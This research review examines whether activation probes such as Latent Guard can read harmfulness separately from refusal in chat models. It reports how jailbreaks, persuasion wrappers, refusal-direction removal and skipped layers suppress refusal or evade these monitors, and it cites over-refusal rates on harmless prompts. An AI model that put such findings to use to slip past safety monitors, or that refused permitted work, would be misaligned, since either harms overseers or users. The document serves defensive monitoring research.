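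The disagreement statistic supports this. It was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. The score at the last instruction token is therefore mostly independent of the individual model's decision. But in six of the 15 models, mostly ones that refuse readily, it still tended to be higher for the harmless prompts that the model refused.

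### The angle between the two directions

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. They take the refusal direction from the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only around 0.1. That is still higher than expected for two random directions, so the two are weakly related.

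A low cosine between two directions is weak evidence that they represent different things. Directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, and the same distinction can yield very different directions when a researcher reads it in different places. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, showed this second problem in four chat models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer. Both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts, in the same chat format and at the same layer. One used the state at the last template token, and the other used the highest value of each vector component across the content tokens.

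The two directions were 73 degrees apart on average, but each separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.9 even when Llorente-Saguer applied it to states read the other way. These measurements don't show whether the directions represent one feature or two. Researchers can learn more about what each direction does by changing the states.

### Reply inversion

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the model's activations on a harmless request makes the model refuse it. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two directions with an ordinary steering experiment, in which they add a vector and watch the reply. The directions might both represent refusal or both represent harm.

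Zhao and colleagues devised a task to distinguish the two possibilities. They describe what the user wants, ask the model whether the request could cause harm, and tell it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model should therefore respond to a harmful request with an affirmative word, whereas in an ordinary conversation it should refuse. Adding a direction that represents harm should push the model towards "Certainly", while adding one that simply makes refusal words more likely should push it towards "No".

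The authors' slides illustrate the results with a request to make a cake and a plainly dangerous request:

| Request | Change to the model's states | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | none | No |
| Harmless | add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | none | Certainly |
| Harmful | subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | add the refusal direction | No |

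Adding the refusal direction to the harmless request is the least informative case, because the answer was already "No" and a vector with no effect would give the same result. The harmful request is a better test. Adding the refusal direction there changed the answer to "No", whereas it should have made "Certainly" more likely if the direction represented danger.

The harmfulness direction leads the model to refuse in an ordinary conversation and to answer "Certainly" when the question asks about harm. A direction that only promoted refusal words, or only promoted agreement, could not produce both effects. A representation of harm that the model uses differently depending on the task explains both.

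A reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum post objected to calling the "No" replies refusals. The refusal rate was the share of replies containing stock refusal phrases in the ordinary steering experiment, but the share of "No" answers in the inversion task. A model that says "No" has answered the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer. The reader argued that the refusal direction had therefore failed to produce a refusal in the inversion task, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal, but accepted that the main comparison between the two directions was unaffected.

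The authors replied that they had told the model to choose between two words, so the refusal rate in this task was the rate of "No". They described the name "refusal direction" as mainly functional. In their view, the direction makes words that mean refusal more likely, and the context determines which ones. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to use such words to refuse. They expected that if the prompt didn't restrict the answer to two words, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No". They agreed that it would be interesting to know whether models represent the idea of declining at all.

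The inversion experiment therefore separates harm from the production of refusal words, but it does not show that harm is separate from the decision to decline. This limitation matters less for monitoring than it might seem, because a probe that reads either the production of refusal words or the decision to decline can fail when refusal fails.

The experiment shows that adding or subtracting the harmfulness direction can affect an answer about harm. A probe, however, depends on how strongly the model's states lie along that direction, and the experiment also doesn't show this for disguised harmful requests.

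### How Latent Guard works

Latent Guard turns the clustering measure into a detector. It computes the difference in cosine similarity at every layer and averages the results:

score(x) = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful mean) − cos(h, harmless mean)]

Each layer has its own harmful mean and harmless mean. The detector has no learned weights, and its threshold is fixed, so it flags any prompt that scores zero or higher. Suppose a model had only three layers, and a prompt's similarities were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.64 to the harmful means and 0.80, 0.78 and 0.52 to the harmless means. The differences would be 0.02, −0.03 and 0.12, which average about 0.04. Latent Guard would therefore flag the prompt, even though the middle layer's difference is negative.

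Mishra and colleagues rebuilt the detector from the original recipe. For each model, it uses 100 harmful requests from two public benchmarks that the model refused, and 100 harmless requests that it answered, including some that only sound dangerous. The groups therefore differ in both harm and refusal. The original recipe is meant to reduce this overlap by adding other requests, including harmful ones that the model answered, to the pool from which it draws the harmful examples. But chat models answer very few of the benchmark requests, so in 14 of the 15 models at least 95% of the harmful examples were still refused ones. The case that Latent Guard detects harm therefore depends on its reading the model at the last instruction token.

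Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on harmful requests that had got past the models through adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates, and on ordinary requests that the models had handled wrongly. It did about as well as Llama Guard 3, or better, across the jailbreak methods. The largest advantage they highlight was on persuasion prompts, which surround a harmful request with arguments for answering it. With Qwen2 as the monitored model, Latent Guard classified 75% of these prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

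All the prompts in that comparison are harmful, so these accuracies are hit rates. A detector that flagged every persuasive prompt, harmless ones included, would have scored 100%. A poor threshold can also give a detector a low hit rate even when it ranks prompts well, and Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that this happened to Llama Guard 3. It flagged only 11% of the persuasive prompts whose plain versions it had flagged, yet the rewording lowered its AUROC by at most 0.03. It still ranked the harmful prompts well, but many of their scores had fallen below its threshold. The gap between 75% and 17.8% is therefore partly a difference in thresholds, and later comparisons at a matched false-alarm rate were much less favourable to Latent Guard.

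### When refusal is gone

Zhao and colleagues measured the harm reading in models that further training had made willing to accept harmful instructions. The reading barely changed, though it should have weakened if it were just a copy of the refusal decision. They concluded that Latent Guard would keep working after this kind of attack.

The project page adds that the training barely changed the refusal reading. If so, these models complied while that reading looked much as it had when they refused. The reading at the last template token normally correlates with the decision, but further training can change the model's behaviour without changing the reading much. A probe at that position might therefore also still work after the retraining. The result supports the idea that models still recognise harm after the training, but it doesn't distinguish the two positions as clearly as the clustering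 results seemed to.

Llorente-Saguer made a broader comparison of 12 small models from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). The models from each family were a base model, a chat model and a version of the chat model whose refusal direction others had removed. With 100 examples per class, a direction fitted to each model separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.982. AUROC differed by no more than 0.003 between the chat models and the versions without the refusal direction. Larger Qwen3.5 models, with up to nine billion parameters, gave similar AUROCs.

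The base models did nearly as well, and the AUROC for these directions varied by at most 0.013 within a family. The signal therefore doesn't depend on a chat model's refusal training, which fits Weng and colleagues' finding that probes could detect harmful prompts before safety training.

A probe may still need refitting after a model changes. In three of the four families, a direction from the base model worked almost as well on the chat model, but in Gemma-3 the direction had rotated by 73 degrees. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a direction fitted to the Gemma-3 chat model detected 75% of harmful prompts, while the base model's direction detected only 17.5%. Removing refusal had less effect. In every family, directions from the chat models lost at most 0.003 AUROC when applied to the versions without refusal.

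These measurements come from tokens in the request, without a chat template. They show that harmful and harmless prompts remain distinguishable there after refusal is removed, but they don't include the last template token of the altered models. Llorente-Saguer deleted the refusal direction from recorded states of the four chat models and then fitted a new probe. For states pooled over the raw request, the AUROC changed by at most 0.01. At the last template token, it fell by between 0.19 and 0.40, including a drop from 0.999 to 0.601 in Llama-3.2-1B. Much of what separated harmful from harmless prompts at that position lay along the refusal direction.

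In the terms of the previous section, this is evidence of causal independence. But the test is easy to pass, since any text classifier would pass it perfectly. A reading that survives must contain something other than refusal, but that could be the wording of the prompt.

### Harm or alarming words

Ordinary test prompts often contain shortcuts unrelated to harm. In one of the most widely used pairs of datasets, Llorente-Saguer found that the harmful prompts always end in a full stop and the harmless ones almost never do. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any directions, but differences in vocabulary and sentence structure are harder to remove.

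Maruyama and Pace measured such shortcuts by following harmfulness directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at 39 points between random initialisation and the finished chat model. At each point they took a difference of means at layer 15 for seven categories of harm, including violence, drug abuse and privacy violations, using general instructions as the harmless prompts.

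On test prompts from the same sources, the AUROC was already very high near the start of training. A model with random weights can't have learned what harm is, but it gives different tokens different vectors, which affect the states in later layers. If certain words are more common in the harmful set, its average state will differ from that of the harmless set, and the difference of means will reflect this.

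To remove the shared vocabulary, Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts. In some categories, early AUROCs fell from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, AUROCs stayed near the maximum even in the random model, so the reworded prompts still contained other clues.

A stricter test paired harmful prompts with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure. On these pairs, the random model scored close to chance, and the AUROC rose fairly steadily during training. When the harmless versions were also paraphrased, so that their sentence structure differed again, high scores reappeared early in training. Differences in sentence form alone could therefore raise the score of a direction that did not represent harm.

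The rise on the structure-matched pairs is evidence that training adds something beyond these shortcuts. Maruyama and Pace's steering experiments on the finished chat model also support this. Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made the model's output incoherent, and scaling them down didn't give reliable control over refusal. Directions from about 100,000 steps onward had modest, predictable effects, and directions from after chat training had strong effects.

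Even the useful directions had uneven effects. The chat model refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. Adding a harmfulness direction could raise that to nearly all of them, while subtracting it lowered refusals only a little. This is consistent with harm being one of several inputs to refusal, and hard to reconcile with the harmfulness direction being the refusal decision itself.

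Wording can still affect the reading at the last instruction token. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard wrongly flagged it at the last instruction token, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused the same request, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the last template token. Both cases fit a separation between the two positions, but the reading at the last instruction token was correct only for Gemma.

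The reply inversion result could occur even if the direction partly represents alarming words. If a model's assessment of harm depends on such words, a direction that represents them could change its answer about harm. The experiment shows that the model can use the direction when it assesses harm, but it doesn't show how sophisticated that assessment is.

### One kind of harm or many

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can vary from one risk category to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. A single harmfulness direction may therefore not represent scams, violence and hate speech equally well. The finding is consistent with a model that recognises different harms in different ways and then refuses them in much the same way. Differences in vocabulary between the categories could also produce part of the pattern at the last instruction token.

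In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted separate linear probes for 55 categories, including employment scams, data theft and weapons, to the outputs of the attention step in Llama-3.1-8B. In every layer but the second-to-last, at least 95% of the probe vectors' total squared length lay along one shared direction, so by this measure the categories are almost one-dimensional.

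Their next experiment supports the opposite conclusion. They deleted each probe's direction from the model's states and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were also highly accurate, so a single direction didn't contain all the information that separated the classes. When Llorente-Saguer deleted a direction and refitted, much less of that information remained. For states pooled over the request, the AUROC fell to an average of 0.60 in the four chat models. The two studies probed different parts of the model and fitted their probes differently, so their results don't directly conflict.

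Shah and colleagues' study has too little data to establish how many dimensions a model's representation of harm has. Each category had only ten prompts, and all the probes used harmless prompts from the same small source, so the direction the probes share may partly represent whatever distinguishes that source from other prompts. On new data, the probes' average accuracy fell from 90% to 65%, even though the harmless prompts in that test were school mathematics problems, which should be easy to tell from harmful requests.

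Deleting all 55 directions from five layers also had little effect on the model's safety. On 100 harmful requests, the share of safe replies went from 89% to 91%. If the model had relied on those directions to recognise what to refuse, deleting them should have lowered that share. Shah and colleagues suggest that the remaining dimensions of harm explain the small effect. Alternatively, the probes may have found differences between the datasets that the model doesn't use when it refuses.

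Maruyama and Pace found that the Olmo model had distinct but related directions for seven kinds of harm. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug-related harm stayed close together throughout training. Privacy remained the clearest outlier, and discrimination and hate speech lay in between. Some of this arrangement already existed in the random model, so it must partly reflect wording. Most of the reorganisation happened in the first 100,000 steps, and the first stage of chat training later moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general direction.

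The number of directions matters for a probe because its training set covers only some kinds of harm. A direction fitted mostly to violence and crime could give low scores to privacy violations, even if the model represents them as harmful. Adding examples from more categories may help, but moving the same probe to another token may not.

### Which parts of the separation claim stand

The causal claim has the best support. In the inversion task, one direction moves a model's answer towards "Certainly" and the other moves it towards "No", although both produce refusals in ordinary conversation. This is direct evidence against treating harm and refusal as one variable, though it covers only three models. Mishra and colleagues' tests on 15 models also support the difference between the two token positions, but the original argument from the missing template does not.

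A model can represent harm and refusal separately while the two remain connected. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* reports that directions related to harm, refusal and instructions in Qwen3-1.7B contain both overlapping and separate information. The representation of harm is also an input to refusal, so weakening that representation can weaken refusal too.

Researchers disagree about how often jailbreaks suppress a model's refusal signal while leaving its harm signal intact. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally suppressed the refusal reading, while the harm reading stayed high for some of them. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports that harm-related features remain detectable in seven open models when they comply. But Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that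 effective jailbreaks suppress the representation of harmfulness. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harm and refusal directions before the model starts its reply, and proposes training that links the two.

It is also unknown whether the harm reading contains more than a good text classifier could learn from the same prompts. Mishra and colleagues distinguish a judgment that the wording alone supports from one that goes beyond the text. Either kind would appear independent of refusal in their tests, so distinguishing them requires a comparison with text classifiers trained on the same examples.

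## Reading earlier or later layers

A probe can stay at one token and still read the model at any depth. The argument for choosing a low layer has four steps:

1. The states in the lower or middle layers already separate harmful requests from harmless ones.
2. The model works out its refusal in higher layers.
3. A jailbreak upsets that later work and leaves the earlier reading of harm intact.
4. A probe on an early layer therefore still flags the request when refusal fails.

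The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good, at least for plainly worded requests. The third step is true of only some jailbreaks, and the conclusion did badly in a layer-by-layer test on 15 models.

### Harm is readable by the middle layers

Weng and colleagues looked for the place where the separation arises by splitting each layer into its two additions to the residual stream, one from attention and one from the MLP. They fitted one probe to the stream just before an addition and another just after it, and took the difference:

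gain = AUROC(state after the addition) − AUROC(state before it)

The gain of an attention or MLP step is the change in AUROC when its output joins the stream, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.88 is a gain of 0.08. The researchers measured this in 18 base models and their 18 chat versions, with one to 27 billion parameters. Both before and after safety training, attention had positive gains, mostly in early layers, while MLP gains were near zero or slightly negative. This fits the architecture, since only attention can bring the words of a request together at one position.

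*SafeDepth* studies systems that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. Its main model is Llama-3-8B. The researchers fitted a separate linear probe to each layer's state at the last input token. They reported a figure for a single layer, layer 16 of 32, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.946 on held-out prompts.

Recurrent-depth models, which run the same layers several times, provide a different kind of evidence. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) studied one family of these models, Ouro, in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. Ouro models normally pass each token through the whole stack four times, but an operator can stop after fewer passes, or loops, to save money. The table compares one loop with four. The refusal gap is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts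 that it refuses. The last column is the cosine similarity between the refusal directions computed after one loop and after four.

| Model | Harm AUROC, one loop | Harm AUROC, four loops | Refusal gap, one loop | Refusal gap, four loops | Cosine of refusal directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
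| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

After one loop, a probe could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as at full depth, but the models had lost much of their tendency to refuse only the harmful ones. In the two smaller models, the refusal direction was still far from its final position. The largest model, whose refusal direction was closest to its final position, kept the most refusal behaviour.

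One loop is a pass through every layer, though, so the table provides little evidence about low layers specifically. Refusal was also among the first abilities the recurrent models lost, but it outlasted mathematics in one ordinary model. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers from Qwen3-1.7B, the model kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

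### Refusal takes shape later, but not all at the end

To find out where refusal arises, Weng and colleagues applied the model's final conversion into word probabilities to states inside the network. They scored each state by how far it favoured refusal words over compliance words:

refusal score = log Σ exp(logits of refusal words) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance words)

A logit is the number the model assigns to a possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The change in this score across an addition measures how strongly that addition pushes towards refusal. The harm-selective push is the average push on harmful prompts minus the average push on harmless ones. For example, an MLP that raises the score by an average of 3 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones has a harm-selective push of 2.

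The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive harm-selective push in the base models, about what an even spread would give, and 64% in the chat models. However, the chat models' inputs used a chat template and the base models' did not. When the researchers gave six pairs of base and chat models the same input and read the same position, the push was still stronger after safety training, but its spread over the layers varied from model to model.

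This method may also detect refusal too late. Weng and colleagues' score records when refusal words become likely, but an earlier state may already contain the decision in a form that the final conversion into words does not reveal.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports evidence for such a delay in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. The difference between the model's average state when it refused and its average state when it complied had a length of 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. At every layer, this difference was nearly at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. Some of the growth may reflect longer vectors in general, since the paper notes that the states at layer 18 are unusually long.

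They also measured how far refused and answered prompts differed along the harm direction. The difference peaked at 0.95 standard deviations at layer 9, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if both groups are bell-shaped with equal spread. Because this compares refused with answered prompts, rather than harmful with harmless ones, the peak marks the layer where the harm reading best predicts whether the model refuses.

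The researchers then added the harm direction at a chosen layer for every token the model generated in answer to harmful prompts. Adding it at layer 5 made the model refuse 87% of the prompts, compared with 93% at layer 8 and 80% at layer 10, but only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Most of the decision seems to have been made by about two-thirds of the way up the model, too early for evidence of harm added after that to change it. The words of the refusal form later. The usable layers for a probe meant to read harm before refusal therefore end well below the late MLPs that Weng and colleagues identified.

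Later layers can still change whether the model refuses. *SafeDepth* reports that, for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 had classified the prompt as harmful. In paired tests that changed one later layer, skipping the layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running a layer that the system had skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change, so a single later layer rarely determines on its own whether the model refuses.

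### Decodable information and information the model uses

A probe's high AUROC shows that some linear combination of a state's numbers separates the two classes, but not whether later layers use that combination. For example, in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a probe on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information between tokens by a recurrent update instead of attention. The probe detected harmful prompts well, but amplifying its direction did not control refusal, while amplifying the difference of means from the same part of the model did.

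Interventions are a better guide to what a model uses, and several of them suggest that refusal does depend on harm information from the middle layers. Weng and colleagues ran matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. At selected layers, they replaced what attention added for the harmless prompt with what it had added for the harmful one, at the position just before the reply. They then repeated the replacement while restoring the original MLP additions in some later layers. These are the refusals per 100 harmless prompts, with reasoning switched off:

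| Model | No change | Attention from the harmful prompt | Same, with later MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, information from attention caused refusals, and this effect depended on later MLPs. Restoring a random set of later MLPs also blocked much of the effect on the models' refusal scores, so the evidence points to later MLPs in general rather than to specific ones. In a repeat of the experiment on fresh prompts, the researchers selected attention layers 10 to 17 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, which are in the middle of the model rather than at the bottom.

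In a single example, *SafeDepth* took the layer-16 state of a request to teach attackers how to exploit login flaws and put it into a request to teach developers how to repair them. The model first said it couldn't provide tutorials, then outlined the repairs. The transplanted state had changed the model's refusal behavior without changing its representation of the task. A random change of the same size had no such effect.

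If a monitoring probe reads the same harm signal that the model uses to refuse, anything that weakens the signal can make both the probe and refusal fail. A probe that reads a signal the model ignores is more likely to fail on different inputs than refusal does. However, a signal with no effect on the model's behaviour may be something that merely accompanies harm in the probe's training prompts, such as certain words.

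### Jailbreaks enter at the bottom of the stack

The clearest cases where refusal fails but a probe can still read harm occur when operators remove computation. Skipping layer 21 cannot change the state at layer 16 in the same pass, because layer 21 runs later. Likewise, stopping a looped model after one loop leaves the state at the end of that loop unchanged.

Someone who writes a jailbreak has no such access. They can change only the prompt, which affects the states from the lowest layer upwards. To leave an early probe working, the jailbreak's effects must pass through the layers the probe reads without moving the states much along the probe's direction, and then disrupt refusal in later layers. Some jailbreaks may do this, but the order of the layers is no reason to expect it.

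Weng and colleagues compared several families of jailbreak in three models. They gave each prompt a recognition score, which averages the outputs of harm probes on selected attention layers, and a decision score, which averages the MLPs' push towards refusal. The family that wraps a request in nested tasks had the lowest recognition scores and the highest success rate. Two families that search automatically for readable wordings had higher recognition scores but produced only a weak push towards refusal. Optimised suffixes hardly reduced the push and succeeded less often. An early probe therefore looks most promising against the readable wordings and least promising against the nested tasks.

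The same overlap can occur in failures that involve no jailbreak. Sarvam-30B answers some harmful requests in Indian languages that it refuses in English. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* attributes this gap mainly to what happens after detection, but detection is also weaker in the Indian languages. The vector that separates harmful from harmless prompts had a length of 37.4 in English and between 22 and 25 in the other languages, and harm probes were about seven percentage points more accurate in English.

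Errors on harmless prompts follow the same pattern. In Weng and colleagues' data, the alarming but harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused had already scored as more harmful at the recognition stage than those it answered. A probe reading that stage would therefore tend to flag them wrongly too.

A detector can perform worse even when the information it needs is still present. When Mishra and colleagues put harmful requests inside persuasive arguments, the AUROC of Latent Guard, the detector that averages over all layers, fell at the last instruction token in all 15 models, by between 0.10 and 0.37. A linear probe at one layer, trained on 2,000 examples per class, showed no such drop. The hidden state evidently still separated the persuasive requests from harmless prompts, but along a direction that the simple class averages did not capture.

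### Coupling to refusal, layer by layer

Mishra and colleagues tested the argument's conclusion directly. They applied Latent Guard's comparison with the harmful and harmless averages at each layer separately. For each layer, they computed the disagreement statistic, which measures how closely a score follows its own model's refusals, and the gain over refusal at a matched false-alarm rate.

At the last template token, scores from layers below about 40% relative depth were as uncoupled from the model's decision as scores from the last instruction token. Coupling rose from 40–50% depth onwards and, in the last layers, approached the level of the model's own probability of opening with a refusal, which is 0.49 on the reworded prompts. On the other main test set, the disagreement statistic was at most 0.01 below 30% depth and between 0.23 and 0.26 above 70%. A designer who wants a score that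 doesn't follow the model's decision can therefore get one by reading an earlier layer.

But probes began to outperform the model's own refusals at the same depth where they became coupled to its decision to refuse. No layer, at either token, gave a probe that was both uncoupled from that decision and better than the refusals.

The low coupling in the lowest layers is partly trivial. At 0% depth, the state at the last template token is the same for every prompt, so a probe there would show no coupling but also couldn't tell prompts apart. Low coupling therefore needs to be considered alongside detection, which was poor at the depths where coupling was low.

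The test used differences from class averages, so a probe with weights trained separately at each layer might do better in the lower half of the model. The curves are also medians over models of different sizes, so they could hide a useful layer in an individual model. The result does rule out the simplest version of the proposal, in which an operator keeps the same detector and moves it to a lower layer.

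### Why the two directions are closest where coupling is low

A curve in *HARC* seems to show the opposite of Mishra and colleagues' curve, in which coupling is lowest below 40% depth and highest near the top. The paper computes a harm direction and a refusal direction at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and plots the cosine similarity between them. The similarity peaks around layer 12 of 32, at about 38% depth, then drops through layers 20 to 28. At layer 27 the two directions are nearly at right angles. Qwen2.5-7B has a similar pattern. Someone choosing a layer from the *HARC* curve would avoid layer 12 and put the probe in the upper part of the model.

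The two findings are compatible, given how *HARC* computes its vectors. *HARC* takes the harm direction from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from a later template token, using the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both. The curve therefore shows how similar the harmful–harmless difference is at the two positions. It does not measure whether the model refused any particular prompt.

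Around layer 12, attention has probably copied information about the request to the template token in much the same form as at the instruction token. The "refusal direction" at that depth would then be mostly a second measure of harm, which would explain both the high cosine and the low coupling. In later layers, the template-token state probably comes to represent the model's decision about whether to refuse. The cosine between its harmful–harmless difference and the one at the instruction token therefore falls, while the coupling rises.

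This account combines two studies, neither of which tested it. Mishra and colleagues' curve is a median over 15 models that do not include Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine could also fall for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as the activation at the template token shifting toward predicting the first word of the reply.

Still, the comparison shows why a cosine curve alone is a poor guide to placing a probe. In layers 20 to 28 the directions are far apart, but a probe at the last template token would read the direction that follows the decision. At the last instruction token, the same layers are much less coupled to the decision. The angle is the same in both cases because it depends only on the two directions.

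The angle between the harm and refusal directions can also change with further training. *HARC* proposes training that links the two directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this training raised their cosine similarity in the trained layers (25 to 28) and the layers above them, but changed it little in the layers below. The average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell from 43% to 9%. An operator who had placed a probe in those layers because harm and refusal were separate there would need to measure the angle again after such an update.

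### What early layers cost

At a low layer, the model has had few steps to combine information from different words. At the bottom of the stack, the state at the last instruction token reflects only that token. In a question about how to kill a stalled program, the meaning of "kill" depends on "program", and the model needs attention and further processing to connect them. A probe that reads the state before then can do little more than score individual words.

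*Decided Upstream, Written Late* measures how much surface form the layers of Sarvam-30B contain. A probe identified which of six languages a prompt was in with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for random guessing. The harm directions for different languages were also very similar at layer 11, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between two Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. In this model, a harm reading therefore depends least on the language of the request in the middle layers.

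But those are also roughly the layers where the decision to refuse forms. In the steering experiments on the same model, the effect of adding the harm direction fell sharply after layers 11 and 12. Mishra and colleagues saw coupling begin to rise at 40–50% depth in theirs. Earlier layers depend more on wording and later layers reflect the decision, so moving a probe away from one problem brings it closer to the other. The range of layers that avoids both may be narrow, and some models may have no such range.

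High AUROCs on ordinary test sets can hide this drawback, as Maruyama and Pace's random-weight model showed. Tests that use similar wording for harmful and harmless prompts are more informative. Bosco and Srinivasan built both kinds of prompts from the same templates, with actions of matched length. A classifier using only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54 on these prompts, while their harm probe reached 0.99, so a model's states can separate harmful from harmless prompts even when surface cues are nearly absent. But when they held out the hardest category of a public benchmark, the AUROC of the model's own probe fell to 0.78, so even this probe depended on training on similar topics.

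Most probes read the residual stream, but in the same study Bosco and Srinivasan read a layer's output before it is added to the stream. In the two transformers they studied most closely, a refusal direction estimated from this attention output could steer the model, while one estimated from the residual stream made the text degenerate. The advantage is less clear for detection, since harm could also be detected from Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream with an AUROC of 1.00. Reading a layer's output alone might show more clearly what that layer contributes, but it omits any information from earlier layers that the layer doesn't repeat.

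### Choosing a layer, or combining several

Developers normally choose a probe's layer by accuracy on held-out prompts of the same kind as the training set. This barely separates good layers from bad ones when many of them score nearly perfectly. On ordinary prompts, every activation monitor in Mishra and colleagues' study had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at both token positions. Their selection rule needed a series of tie-breakers, the last of which was to take the middle layer. Reworded harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound alarming are more useful for choosing a layer, provided the developer doesn't later report results on the same prompts.

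Reading many layers avoids the choice, but a plain average has a cost. Latent Guard gives the lowest layer the same weight as the highest. Mishra and colleagues tried a variant that leaves out the first quarter of the layers and rescales each component of the state to a common spread. At the last instruction token, with 100 examples per class, these were the medians on the reworded prompts:

| Version of Latent Guard | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at the matched false-alarm rate | Disagreement statistic |
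|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.62 | 23% | 0.05 |
| Without the first quarter, rescaled | 0.72 | 29% | 0.12 |

The variant detected more, though still less than the models' own refusals, which caught 32%. It was also somewhat more coupled to those refusals. Both changes fit the idea that low layers contribute wording and high layers contribute some of the decision. But the researchers changed the rescaling and the set of layers together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the layers alone.

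With more training data, a single well-chosen layer did better than an average over all layers. Using 2,000 examples per class at the last instruction token, Latent Guard's average over layers had an AUROC of 0.65. Taking the difference of means at one layer raised this to 0.74, and learning the weights at that layer raised it to 0.81. None of the three clearly beat refusal at the same false-alarm rate.

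Another approach is to keep readings from the two stages separate and let a second classifier combine them. Weng and colleagues built such a system from their recognition and decision measurements. Once the model has read a prompt, the classifier predicts whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Depending on the prediction, the system may add a reminder to be safe, to be helpful, or both, before the model replies. The researchers tested this on prompts that eight models had previously handled wrongly:

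| Measurements used | Jailbreaks that still succeeded | Harmless prompts still refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, no reminder | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Recognition only | 39.9% | 74.3% |
| Decision only | 37.2% | 67.5% |
| Both | 35.2% | 55.7% |

These figures depend both on how well the reminders work and on how well the classifier reads the model. A safety reminder on every prompt, with no classifier, cut successful jailbreaks to 30.5%, but the model refused 85.2% of the harmless prompts. Adding the recognition measurements to the decision measurements reduced needless refusals by 12 percentage points but successful jailbreaks by only two, so in this system the earlier reading mainly helped correct over-refusal.

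## Reading one prompt token or many

A probe's designer must also decide how many prompt tokens to read. Many probes read only the final one, because the model has processed the whole prompt by then and a single vector gives a single score. Such a probe works only if attention has carried the evidence of harm to that position. When a harmful request sits inside a long role-play script, the final token's activation may mostly reflect the script.

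A probe that reads the tokens of the request might also be more independent of refusal. The decision to refuse seems to form largely at the template tokens that follow the request, and because attention is causal, nothing computed there can affect the states at earlier positions.

### Final-token probes miss wrapped requests

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested final-token probes on three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system in which an extra component steers the model towards refusal only when the probe flags a prompt as harmful. Each probe compresses the final state into 64 numbers and classifies the prompt from those. The training data contained plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts but no jailbreaks.

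Doda gave the probes new harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak templates. A third test used XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. These are the shares that the probes flagged:

| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
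| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but the false-alarm rates on XSTest are already high. The probes caught at least 96% of the plainly worded requests in two other benchmarks, so unfamiliar topics don't explain the misses.

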